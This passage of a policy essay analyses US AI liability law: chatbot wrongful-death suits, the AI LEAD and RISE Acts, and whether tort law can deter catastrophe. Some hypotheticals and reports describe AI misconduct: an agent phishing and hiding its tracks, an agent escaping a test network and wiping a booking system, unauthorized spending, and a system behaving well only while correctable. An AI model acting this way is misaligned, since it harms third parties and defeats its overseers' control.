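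*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports that her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, emotional distress, unjust enrichment and violations of Florida's deceptive trade practices law. Losing on one theory would not necessarily have ended her case. If the judge had decided that the app was a service, for example, the negligence claim could still have survived.

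McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the defendants argued that the app was a service, and that the judge disagreed because Garcia's complaint concerned alleged design defects. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those defects. The judge therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A claim about a missing age check would be of the first kind. A claim about a character's remark that death is peaceful is harder to classify, because the remark expresses an idea but may also result from how the company trained the model.

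The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Some headlines said she had found the chatbot to be a product and not speech, which overstated her ruling. The company could have raised the issue again after both sides had gathered evidence.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported. The terms were not immediately available. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on products. The settlements suggest that the defendants took the claims seriously, but without the amounts it is hard to judge how much liability cost them.

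On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quoted the company's explanation that it had faced "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing and staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The company hoped the bankruptcy would resolve all remaining claims against it, including those by states. People still suing it may have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

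Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, subject to higher bids. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, Character.AI expected to sell the business by late November or early December and planned to close the app if no suitable buyer came forward.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam. Edelson, a law firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project represented them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents accused the company of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

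The family's strict liability claim was that ChatGPT had not performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California law allows a claimant to argue this without describing a safer design. The AI LEAD Act might be less generous, because it is unclear whether its strict liability claims require proof of a reasonable alternative design. But the family could keep its state-law claim even if Congress passed the bill.

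The parents could propose a safer design anyway. They alleged that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they proved this, the company would struggle to argue that a block was impractical.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The AI LEAD Act would weaken this defense by holding developers strictly liable for defects even when users misused the product in foreseeable ways. OpenAI could still argue that something other than a defect caused the death.

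In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health. The Raines' case was one of them, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). As of December 2026, their case does not seem to have produced a verdict, or a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its answers are protected speech.

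In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, developed the Raines' argument about copyright. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached her off her seizure medication before she died. They relied on OpenAI's published model specification, which barred ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", they argued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

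The Wan case also shows the risk to a company of publishing such a document. Lummis wanted to offer immunity in return for a published specification, at least when a professional used the product. OpenAI published one without any promise of immunity, and a grieving family used it as evidence.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In the fall of 2025, a year after Garcia sued and a few months after the judge allowed her product liability claims, it announced that it would no longer let users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its characters. That removed the app's main attraction for teenagers, which a company would be unlikely to do just for appearances. But parents, journalists and legislators were also criticizing the company by then, and it mentioned only "questions that have been raised" about teenagers' use of the technology, so it is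 unclear how much the lawsuit influenced the decision.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improvements it hoped to make to its safeguards, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. It had probably started this work earlier or known the suit was coming, since it could hardly have planned them in a day. In August 2026, a year after the suit, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

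OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, which many plaintiffs blamed, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. Critics had called the model too agreeable. Companies replace old models for many reasons, including cost, so the lawsuits may have had little to do with the decision.

Lawsuits likely contributed to the changes for minors, because both companies acted while parents were suing them. How much the lawsuits contributed, and whether the changes prevented injuries, is much less clear. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed one of its October suits over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and alleged that ChatGPT's safeguards were still insufficient.

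### Does state law already do this?

None of these families needed the AI LEAD Act to get into court, and both companies made their changes while facing claims under existing law. So the best evidence the bill's supporters have that liability works is also evidence that states already provide it. The Center for Humane Technology's claim that consumers had "no clear path to accountability" was fair in 2025, if it meant the path was uncertain. But by late 2026, people had filed dozens of private suits against OpenAI alone.

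Some claimants have won without persuading a court that software is a product. In the California trial against Meta and YouTube, the court refused to extend product liability to social media, but the jury still found the companies negligent. Courts have also been willing to hear claims over harm to people who were not using a chatbot themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI failed to stop a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

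State attorneys general can also use consumer protection laws to sue over deceptive claims about safety, which can be easier to prove than a defect in a model. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI under such laws in their own state courts, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observed that the states "did not wait" for federal AI rules.

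The states asked for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also asked for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The AI LEAD Act's endorsers had not asked for anything so directly aimed at preventing catastrophe. A judge may well refuse to impose those limits, because controlling a company's research goes well beyond stopping it from misleading consumers about a chatbot.

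The AI LEAD Act would still fill some gaps. OpenAI's motions in Florida show that companies will keep arguing that chatbots are not products, and they could win in some states and lose in others. The bill would settle whether chatbots are products for federal claims. It would also give every claimant four years to sue, while some states allow two, and restrict the terms of service that companies use to limit their liability.

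The bill could not settle the question of speech. Its text on congress.wiki declares that its rules apply "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress can't remove a constitutional defense by declaring that it doesn't apply. Courts would still have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, as the judge in Garcia's case tried to do.

The AI LEAD Act would probably matter more to people with smaller losses than to families like the Garcias and the Raines. Lawyers will take a case over a teenager's death because the damages could be large, but few would take one for a woman who lost $20,000 by following a chatbot's tax advice. The bill would let her sue for that loss, and the developer might have to pay her lawyers if she won.

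## The case against new federal liability

The AI LEAD Act would let people with fairly small losses, such as a woman misled by a chatbot's tax advice, sue in federal court. Its opponents see this as a fault because a free tool that helped a million people and misled a few hundred could cost its maker more in legal fees than the tool ever earned.

### Experiments and open release

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, said in Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models openly and improve them. He argued that strict liability for "unreasonably dangerous" systems would have discouraged this.

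AlphaFold is a weak example because a wrong prediction is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. It might waste a month of a chemist's work, but drug companies test compounds extensively before selling them, so a patient would struggle to trace an injury back to the prediction. The same article in the libertarian magazine gives a better example, a Johns Hopkins method for training models to outline tumors. The models take one or two minutes to do work that takes an unassisted radiologist at least 30. A missed tumor can kill someone, and researchers who gave such a model away would have no sales revenue to pay for their legal defense.

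The AI LEAD Act's strict liability rule covers "distribution" as well as sale, so it applies to free software. It is especially hard on developers who let anyone download a model's weights, because a stranger can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Developers know that people do this, so they might be unable to use the defense of substantial modification, which covers only changes they could not reasonably have anticipated. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective when it was released, perhaps by arguing that safeguards anyone can remove are a defect.

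The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* predicted that similar provisions in Senator Blackburn's proposal would make startups hesitate and open-source communities retreat. Neither the Center nor Barkley named a project that fear of lawsuits had stopped. Senator Lummis didn't name one either when she argued for immunity, although abandoned projects rarely leave much evidence.

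Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized the Illinois liability shield, thinks the worry about innovation is overstated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, he argues, companies will keep investing even when they must pay for the harm it does, just as factories can make useful goods and still pay for their pollution. This argument works well for a company that sells a chatbot but is less convincing for a researcher who gives a model away, because she would pay for the harm and receive almost none of the benefit. Congress could meet much of the objection by exempting noncommercial releases from strict liability while leaving negligence claims in place.

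Reason also argues on principle that the person who misuses a tool should be held responsible, and expects that Hawley would object to making gun manufacturers pay for murders. But the parents who testified to the Senate described teenagers who used chatbots as intended, by talking to them. The gun comparison fits deliberate crimes better. Even in those cases, Congress gave gun makers a special shield against most such suits in 2005, so ordinary tort law had not reliably protected them.

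### Whether judges can set the standard

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argued in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it was too early to make tort law the main way of controlling AI. He thought norms for AI were still forming, unlike those for careful driving, and that judges without technical training might steer AI's development in ways nobody intended. He still called cases like Megan Garcia's "unquestionably warranted".

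Frazier had similar doubts about the states, which were considering most of the country's more than 1,000 draft AI bills. He argued that state attorneys general lacked expertise, that there were too few qualified auditors, and that only the largest companies could afford to track dozens of different laws. He wanted Congress to prevent this fragmentation.

A later critique of the AI LEAD Act lends some support to his concern about judges. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, asked what counts as a "defect" in software and questioned the rule that lets a court infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from one. Courts can say that soda bottles don't ordinarily explode, but a large model's ordinary behavior depends on its training data, its safeguards, the product around it and what the user typed. State courts that allow this inference usually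 require the claimant to rule out other reasonable causes, and Lanphear thought the Act would be easier on claimants.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replied to Frazier's article eight days after it appeared and drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Weil argued that an agency must decide how dangerous AI is before it can write rules or approve models, although experts disagree widely about that, while courts can wait for an actual injury. Liability would meanwhile give companies, which know their own systems best, a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of.

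Weil agreed with Frazier that negligence has limits. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expected courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company had used established safety methods but not whether it should have built such a system yet. He therefore preferred strict liability, which gives a company reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

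His example was an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not find out. Today, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected, and there may not be one. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, they would instead have to show that a person who did the same things would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen the agent's conduct. The developer would then pay, however careful it had been.

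A judge could apply that test without understanding neural networks, because courts already know what identity theft is. The AI LEAD Act would require more of the judge, who would have to assess alternative designs or decide what counts as a defect. Weil's reply to Frazier's doubts about judges is therefore stronger for the Rhode Island bill than for the AI LEAD Act.

Weil argued that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state and that strict liability involves no compliance steps that could differ between states. That understates the variety, since state laws also differ on time limits, damages and who pays when one defendant can't. Weil conceded an argument for federal liability rules, which Congress could coordinate with requirements for insurance and safety testing.

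Weil worried more about a "regulatory vacuum". The House had just passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and he doubted that Congress would replace those laws. The moratorium never became law, and Reason reports that Senators Blackburn and Maria Cantwell kept what remained of it, a condition on federal broadband money, out of the final budget law that July.

Frazier's argument has weakened somewhat since then, because state laws now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which courts can use as a benchmark for a company's conduct. Courts still have no such benchmark for how a companion chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager.

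### Developers who cannot see the product

A company that trains a model may know nothing about the products other businesses build on it. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include xAI, made this point to the Federal Trade Commission. A startup that builds a customer service assistant chooses and tunes the model, writes its instructions, decides what it will refuse and designs the interface, and the company that trained the model may never learn that the assistant exists. NetChoice was discussing duties to inform consumers, not the AI LEAD Act, but its reasoning also applies to liability for injuries.

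Suppose a startup builds a diet coach on a model rented from an AI lab and instructs it to praise users for every pound they lose, and a user with anorexia collapses. The user could sue the startup, which counts as a developer under the Act because it designed the coach. She could also sue the lab, arguing that a well-designed model would have refused the instruction. Writing instructions for a rented model is normal use, so the lab could not call it a substantial modification. The lab's best defense would be that the startup's instruction caused the harm and the model was not defective.

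Future of Life Institute (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that powerful developers use their contracts to push responsibility onto small companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. The diet startup can rewrite its instructions, but it can't retrain the model. The Act's ban on contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would help here.

NetChoice's argument is strongest for models that people download. A laboratory that runs a model on its own servers processes every request the startup sends and can look for signs of abuse unless it has promised not to. The Act doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

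### Past conduct and ordinary software

The AI LEAD Act would apply to past harm, which is hard to defend as a way of making companies careful, because no company can redesign a product it sold three years ago. Applying it to past harm could also make a developer strictly liable for software that courts in its state treated as a service at the time.

The main argument for applying the AI LEAD Act to past harm is fairness to the people who suffered it. Developers already had a duty to take reasonable care, so a new federal negligence claim would hardly surprise them. Strict liability would be a bigger change. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed Congress to impose new costs for old conduct. It let Congress require coal companies to pay benefits to former miners with black lung disease, but in 1998 it blocked another retroactive charge on a former coal company. Congress could avoid most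 of this problem by applying only the negligence provisions to past harm, or by not applying the bill to past harm at all, as Blackburn's draft seems to have done.

The Act's definition of AI is also a problem because it covers nearly all software. A colleague at Lanphear's firm, introducing her critique, said the current majority rule does not treat electronic data as a product for strict liability. The Act would reverse that rule for payroll programs and route planners as well as chatbots.

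The Act's broad definition could expose sellers of ordinary software to large claims when their programs fail, although supporters could reply that nobody can sue without a harm and a proven failing. These sellers rely on contracts that cap what they owe for such failures, and the Act would let courts strike down caps they found unreasonable. A company selling a $50 tax program might face claims for thousands of dollars from each of many customers over a single arithmetic mistake. The definition could easily be narrower, as it is in the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes.

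### Lawsuits over words

Many of the harms that chatbots cause come from what they write, so juries may be asked to punish developers for text. The Consumer Choice Center warned that developers facing vague standards would filter aggressively and avoid controversial topics. Its warning concerned the powers Blackburn would give the Federal Trade Commission, but fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. A chatbot could refuse to tell a novelist how a character might poison her husband because the developer was worried about the rare user who planned to do it.

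NetChoice relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about what to show as protected editorial activity. NetChoice argues that the same protection covers the ranking, filtering and refining of an AI model's expressive outputs. But the Court declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and the case did not involve chatbots. The argument would also make it harder for a company to claim Section 230 immunity, because that defense requires someone else to have provided the content, and the company would be calling the chatbot's answer its own expression. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning against TikTok.

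The AI LEAD Act's findings disclaim any effect on speech, but its definition of harm includes injury to reputation, which usually comes from words. If a chatbot falsely reported that a mayor had taken bribes, he could try to sue the developer under strict liability. The Supreme Court does not allow liability without fault for defamation, at least on matters of public concern, and requires public officials to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A court would probably refuse to apply the Act to the mayor's claim. Congress could avoid the conflict by removing injury to reputation from the definition of harm.

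Claims about age checks, crisis referrals or a character that won't end a role-play raise fewer problems, because they concern how a product works. NetChoice unintentionally helped such claims when it told the Commission that reasonable consumers expect AI products to refuse dangerous or illegal requests. A family suing over a chatbot that didn't refuse could quote that statement.

### No new rules, or the existing ones

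Some opponents want less liability than developers face now. The Consumer Choice Center asked for safe harbors for companies and a federal standard that would displace state rules on developing and deploying models. Reason mainly welcomed the likely failure of most of the federal bills.

Other opponents accept lawsuits but want to keep existing law unchanged. *A New Era of Prosperity*, from the industry group American Innovators Network, calls for vigorous enforcement of liability and consumer protection statutes against malicious uses, and opposes regulating "how AI is built". It is unclear how this approach would treat a claim like Garcia's, which was about how a chatbot was built and involved no malicious user.

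A respectable legal argument supports leaving tort law to the states. As Lanphear noted, product liability has historically been state law, and a uniform federal version appears unprecedented. Senators filibustered an attempt to create one in the 1980s. The AI LEAD Act would not even make the law uniform, since states could still impose stricter rules, and companies would face a federal claim in addition to the state ones.

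Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) answers that existing law can't work as intended while courts are unsure whether AI models are products, because developers exploit the uncertainty. Its model bill for the states would remove that uncertainty but leave state product liability law otherwise unchanged. This would be a much smaller change than creating a new federal right to sue.

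### Ball's alternative

Dean Ball, a former technology adviser to the Trump administration, has the most developed proposal for keeping ordinary tort law. He opposes government approval of models. When Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department before release, Ball called the plan "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. In his draft statute that year, he chose tort law over licensing but gave the government a larger role than many of his allies would like.

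Ball would have courts in ordinary tort cases consider how the developer distributed its model and who had "material control" when the harm occurred. Material control means having the technical ability and legal authority to direct or change the system in that situation. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would normally have it, but a developer whose model a stranger had downloaded and altered would not. This addresses NetChoice's complaint without deciding cases in advance, because the draft creates no new defense and no presumption either way.

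Ball would require model specifications from the most popular chatbots and published safety frameworks from the biggest spenders on advanced AI. Each framework would have to state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it manages risks from its own internal use of AI, what would make it stop training or deployment, and which executives are responsible. The draft does not expressly require companies to follow their frameworks, though the Federal Trade Commission could probably treat a broken public promise as deception.

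This compulsory disclosure would help injured people sue, whereas the RISE Act's voluntary disclosure would help companies defend themselves. Suppose a pharmacist relies on a chatbot with 30 million American users, and a patient receives the wrong dose. Under Ball's draft, the company would have had to publish its specification if minors could foreseeably use the chatbot, and the patient could use it as evidence in a negligence suit. Under the RISE Act, the company could choose to publish its specification to help defeat the suit. If the pharmacist had used a specialist tool with 5,000 customers, Ball's draft would not require a specification, but the patient could still sue and demand the company's records. The RISE Act would give the toolmaker a reason to publish one, but it would take away the patient's negligence claim.

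Ball's three-year pause on some state rules might also interfere with liability, though he wants to preserve it. The pause would cover new mental health obligations that regulate how developers train or release models. Suits like Garcia's would continue, because they rest on general tort law. But the pause might block a state law making developers liable for emotional distress their models cause children, such as the bill Anthropic supported in Illinois. The draft contains no rule for statutes that change liability without prescribing safety measures.

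### What AI companies have said

The leading AI companies do not seem to have taken public positions on either the RISE Act or the AI LEAD Act, except for Bria AI, which endorsed the AI LEAD Act. The larger companies have mostly shown their views on liability in disputes over state bills and in court.

OpenAI's support for the Illinois shield against liability for catastrophes was a shift for the company, which had until then mostly opposed restrictive bills, according to PPC Land (2026). Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, later called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main feature.

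By July, OpenAI was praising the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described them as steps toward a national standard, a process he called "reverse federalism". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that only state attorneys general can enforce these laws and that injured people have no right to sue under them. Supporting these laws is consistent with OpenAI's argument in the Florida lawsuits that ChatGPT is not a product.

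Anthropic has been more open to liability, at least in Illinois, where it opposed the shield and supported the rival bill on harm to children. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that good transparency legislation must ensure "accountability for the companies developing this powerful technology". But Anthropic also backed SB 315, under which injured people cannot sue.

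## Whether lawsuits can deter a catastrophe

Senators Lummis and Durbin wrote their bills with doctors' software and children's chatbots in mind, respectively. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay, and it might not fit the wording of either bill.

### An attacker uses a chatbot

Suppose a man with no professional license uses a company's chatbot to help plan a poisoning that kills 400 people, and he dies in the attack. The RISE Act would not protect the company, because its immunity applies only when a learned professional is serving a client. The Act also creates no cause of action, so the victims' families would sue under state law, probably for negligence.

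But some disasters begin in professional work. Suppose a licensed engineer uses an AI tool to size the pressure valves at a chemical plant, and a wrong answer leads to an explosion that kills 300 neighbors. The text the U.S. Senate printed has no exception for large disasters. If the developer had met the conditions and had not been reckless, it would owe the neighbors nothing, even if it had tested the tool carelessly. They could sue the engineer if he had also been careless, but he would be far less able to pay than the developer, and his insurance might cover only a few million dollars.

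The AI LEAD Act would give the 400 families a federal claim. Strict liability fits their case best because it covers foreseeable misuse. The largest developers test whether their models could help people make weapons, so they would struggle to call this misuse unforeseeable. The families could also allege careless design and point to a competitor's chatbot that refused the same requests. A claim over missing warnings would fail, since no warning would have deterred a murderer. A warranty claim is more promising, since the model card could count as an express warranty if it stated that the chatbot refused to help with poisons.

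Causation would be the hardest part of the case, and the company could use the defense that OpenAI raised over the Florida State University shooting. Courts often find that a deliberate crime breaks the link between a company's failure and the harm, but not always when the company was careless precisely because it ignored the risk of that crime. The bill requires proximate cause without defining it, so judges would have to decide whether the crime breaks the link.

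Even if the families won, they might collect only a small part of their damages. The attacker would count as a deployer under the bill, and his deliberate misuse would make him liable too. The bill's confusing rule on shared fault could then limit what the company owes to its own share of the harm. If a jury set damages at $4 billion and assigned 90 percent of the fault to the attacker, the company might owe $400 million, and the families would never collect the rest.

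The bill also gives officials little power to act before an attack. Under the Senate's printed text, an attorney general can seek an injunction for a violation of the developer liability section, but that section makes a developer liable only after someone has suffered harm. An attorney general who learned from a whistleblower that a chatbot was explaining how to make poisons would first have to find someone the flaw had hurt. One earlier poisoning might be enough, so the bill could prevent a disaster if a smaller injury came first.

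### An agent escapes during a test

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI agent on a simulated network. The agent gets out and wipes a freight company's booking system, costing the company $30 million. The RISE Act would again leave existing law unchanged, because no professional was serving a client.

The AI LEAD Act would give the freight company no clear right to sue, because companies are not on its list of who may bring a case. Independent drivers who lost a week's pay could sue as individuals, because the definition of harm covers financial injury. A state attorney general could ask a judge to order safer testing but would have trouble recovering the $30 million the company lost.

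The drivers would also face a problem, because strict liability depends on whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and the developer had neither sold nor distributed this agent. The rule on alternative designs refers to the same time. The drivers' best argument would be that careless testing is careless design, because the bill defines design to include "testing". The basic ground for a careless design claim does not mention a sale. A court would have to decide whether the rule on alternative designs defeats the claim or doesn't apply to a product that nobody has sold.

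The freight company would probably have to sue for negligence under state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The claimant still has to prove that the developer was careless. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue, but it mostly covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and it expressly rules out claims over the negligent design of software.

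### Shavell's four conditions

Congress could fix many of these gaps with better drafting. Whether a well-drafted liability law could deter a catastrophe is an economic question. The standard treatment is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It compares lawsuits with safety rules that apply before any harm occurs and identifies four conditions that determine which works better.

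The first is who knows more about the danger. If a company understands its risks and the cost of reducing them better than officials do, the threat of damages lets it use that knowledge to choose precautions, whereas an official might order the wrong ones. AI developers know their own systems best, but their understanding is still limited. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that AI agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise them closely. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

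Shavell's second condition is whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause or would be judgment-proof. The third is whether the company might escape a lawsuit, as often happens when an illness appears decades after exposure to a chemical or when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm.

Victims can't sue a developer they can't identify, and AI agents have already made it harder to identify who caused an attack. In May 2026, an attack on the software registry RubyGems forced it to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

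The fourth condition is administrative cost. Liability usually costs less to run than licensing, because courts spend time only on products that hurt someone. For most software, this is a strong argument for liability.

Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favored liability, and that the risks of an injurer being unable to pay or escaping suit favored regulation. He also argued that many activities need both. AI fits this pattern. Liability should work fairly well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the developer can pay and the customer knows whom to sue. If an attack kills thousands of people, the developer probably can't pay for the harm, which matters more than any savings on administration.

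### Why a company might ignore most of the risk

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the harm, is $10 billion a year. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. The other $9 billion falls on victims, who would receive no compensation for it.

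Suppose a precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion a year in expected harm, so the company ought to take it. But the company itself would save only $500 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would decline, even if courts were certain to hold it liable for all the harm.

A company worth $1 trillion would have more to lose and would face the full $10 billion, at least on paper, though much of its value would vanish once investors learned what it owed. Greater wealth would not solve the problem for the worst disasters, because if an AI system killed most of humanity, there would be no one to sue and no court to hear the case.

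Companies can become judgment-proof long before a catastrophe. In its bankruptcy filing, Character.AI estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint. The bankruptcy doesn't show that expecting never to pay in full had made the company careless.

### Weil's remedy

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, who argued for liability in his exchange with Kevin Frazier, proposed punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The company would compensate the victim and also pay for the risk of catastrophe it had imposed on everyone else.

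ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a very small example, in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorization. The same failure of its safeguards might have allowed much larger losses, but compensation would cover only the user's actual loss. Weil is concerned with failures of this kind in systems that could do damage on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

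In the illustration above, the company ignores $9 billion a year of expected harm. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss that causes $50 million in damage. If a court added $90 billion in punitive damages to each near miss, the company would expect to pay another $9 billion a year, equal to the harm it ignores. The precaution would then be worth its $2 billion cost if it also halved near misses, because it would save the company $4.5 billion a year in expected punitive damages and $500 million in its own share of the catastrophe.

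The size of the award depends heavily on how often near misses happen.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed for each one | Could a $100 billion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $45 billion | Yes |
| 10 percent | $90 billion | Barely |
| 5 percent | $180 billion | No |
| 1 percent | $900 billion | No |

Weil also proposes that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so that developers would be strictly liable. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurance would pay victims when the company couldn't, and a company that reduced its risk could earn a lower premium.

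Neither bill contains this combination. The AI LEAD Act provides for neither punitive damages nor insurance. A judge could in theory set one of its civil penalties high enough to reflect a near miss, but few would without clearer instructions from Congress. The RISE Act could work against Weil's approach. If an accountant's AI agent moved a client's money without permission, the Act's immunity might block the client's negligence claim against the developer, removing a chance to make the developer pay damages for an early warning of worse harm.

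### Objections to the remedy

A company might have no serious accidents before one that kills a million people. This is especially plausible if a dangerous AI system behaves well while people can still correct it, because small failures would reveal the danger. Weil accepts that his punitive damages proposal depends on smaller harms coming first. The insurance requirement answers this objection better, because a developer would have to buy coverage before anything went wrong. Supporters can also point out that AI agents have already caused several lesser incidents, though nobody knows whether the underlying failures resemble those that would cause a catastrophe.

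Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing disasters. For example, a developer could block the small unauthorized purchases that lead to lawsuits but leave a rarer, more dangerous flaw unfixed. Weil therefore wants the largest awards in cases where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. The principle is sensible, but a jury would need expert testimony to apply it.

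As the table shows, the necessary award can exceed what any company could pay. The company would still have a stronger incentive than before. A 5 percent chance of losing its entire $100 billion over a near miss would add an expected $5 billion a year to the $1 billion it already faced, bringing the total to $6 billion of the $10 billion. But the award would destroy a company over an accident that cost $50 million, and the first person to sue could receive an enormous windfall. Some states already send part of punitive damages to a public fund, which would address the windfall, but the company would still go bankrupt.

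Courts may refuse to award these damages. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, and some cap the amount. Weil would drop the misconduct requirement in these cases. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example would be 1,800 times.

The best precedent for basing punitive damages on potential harm is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times larger than the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But that damage would have fallen mainly on the company that received the award. In 2007 the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the harm in Weil's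 calculation would be to such people. Congress could avoid part of this problem with a civil penalty paid to the government, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

The calculation also requires an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the right award in the example would fall from $90 billion to $900 million. In his reply to Frazier, Weil claimed that courts have an advantage over agencies. His punitive damages would remove much of that advantage, because a jury would have to guess how dangerous AI is just as an agency would, though the jury would have a real accident to examine.

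### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

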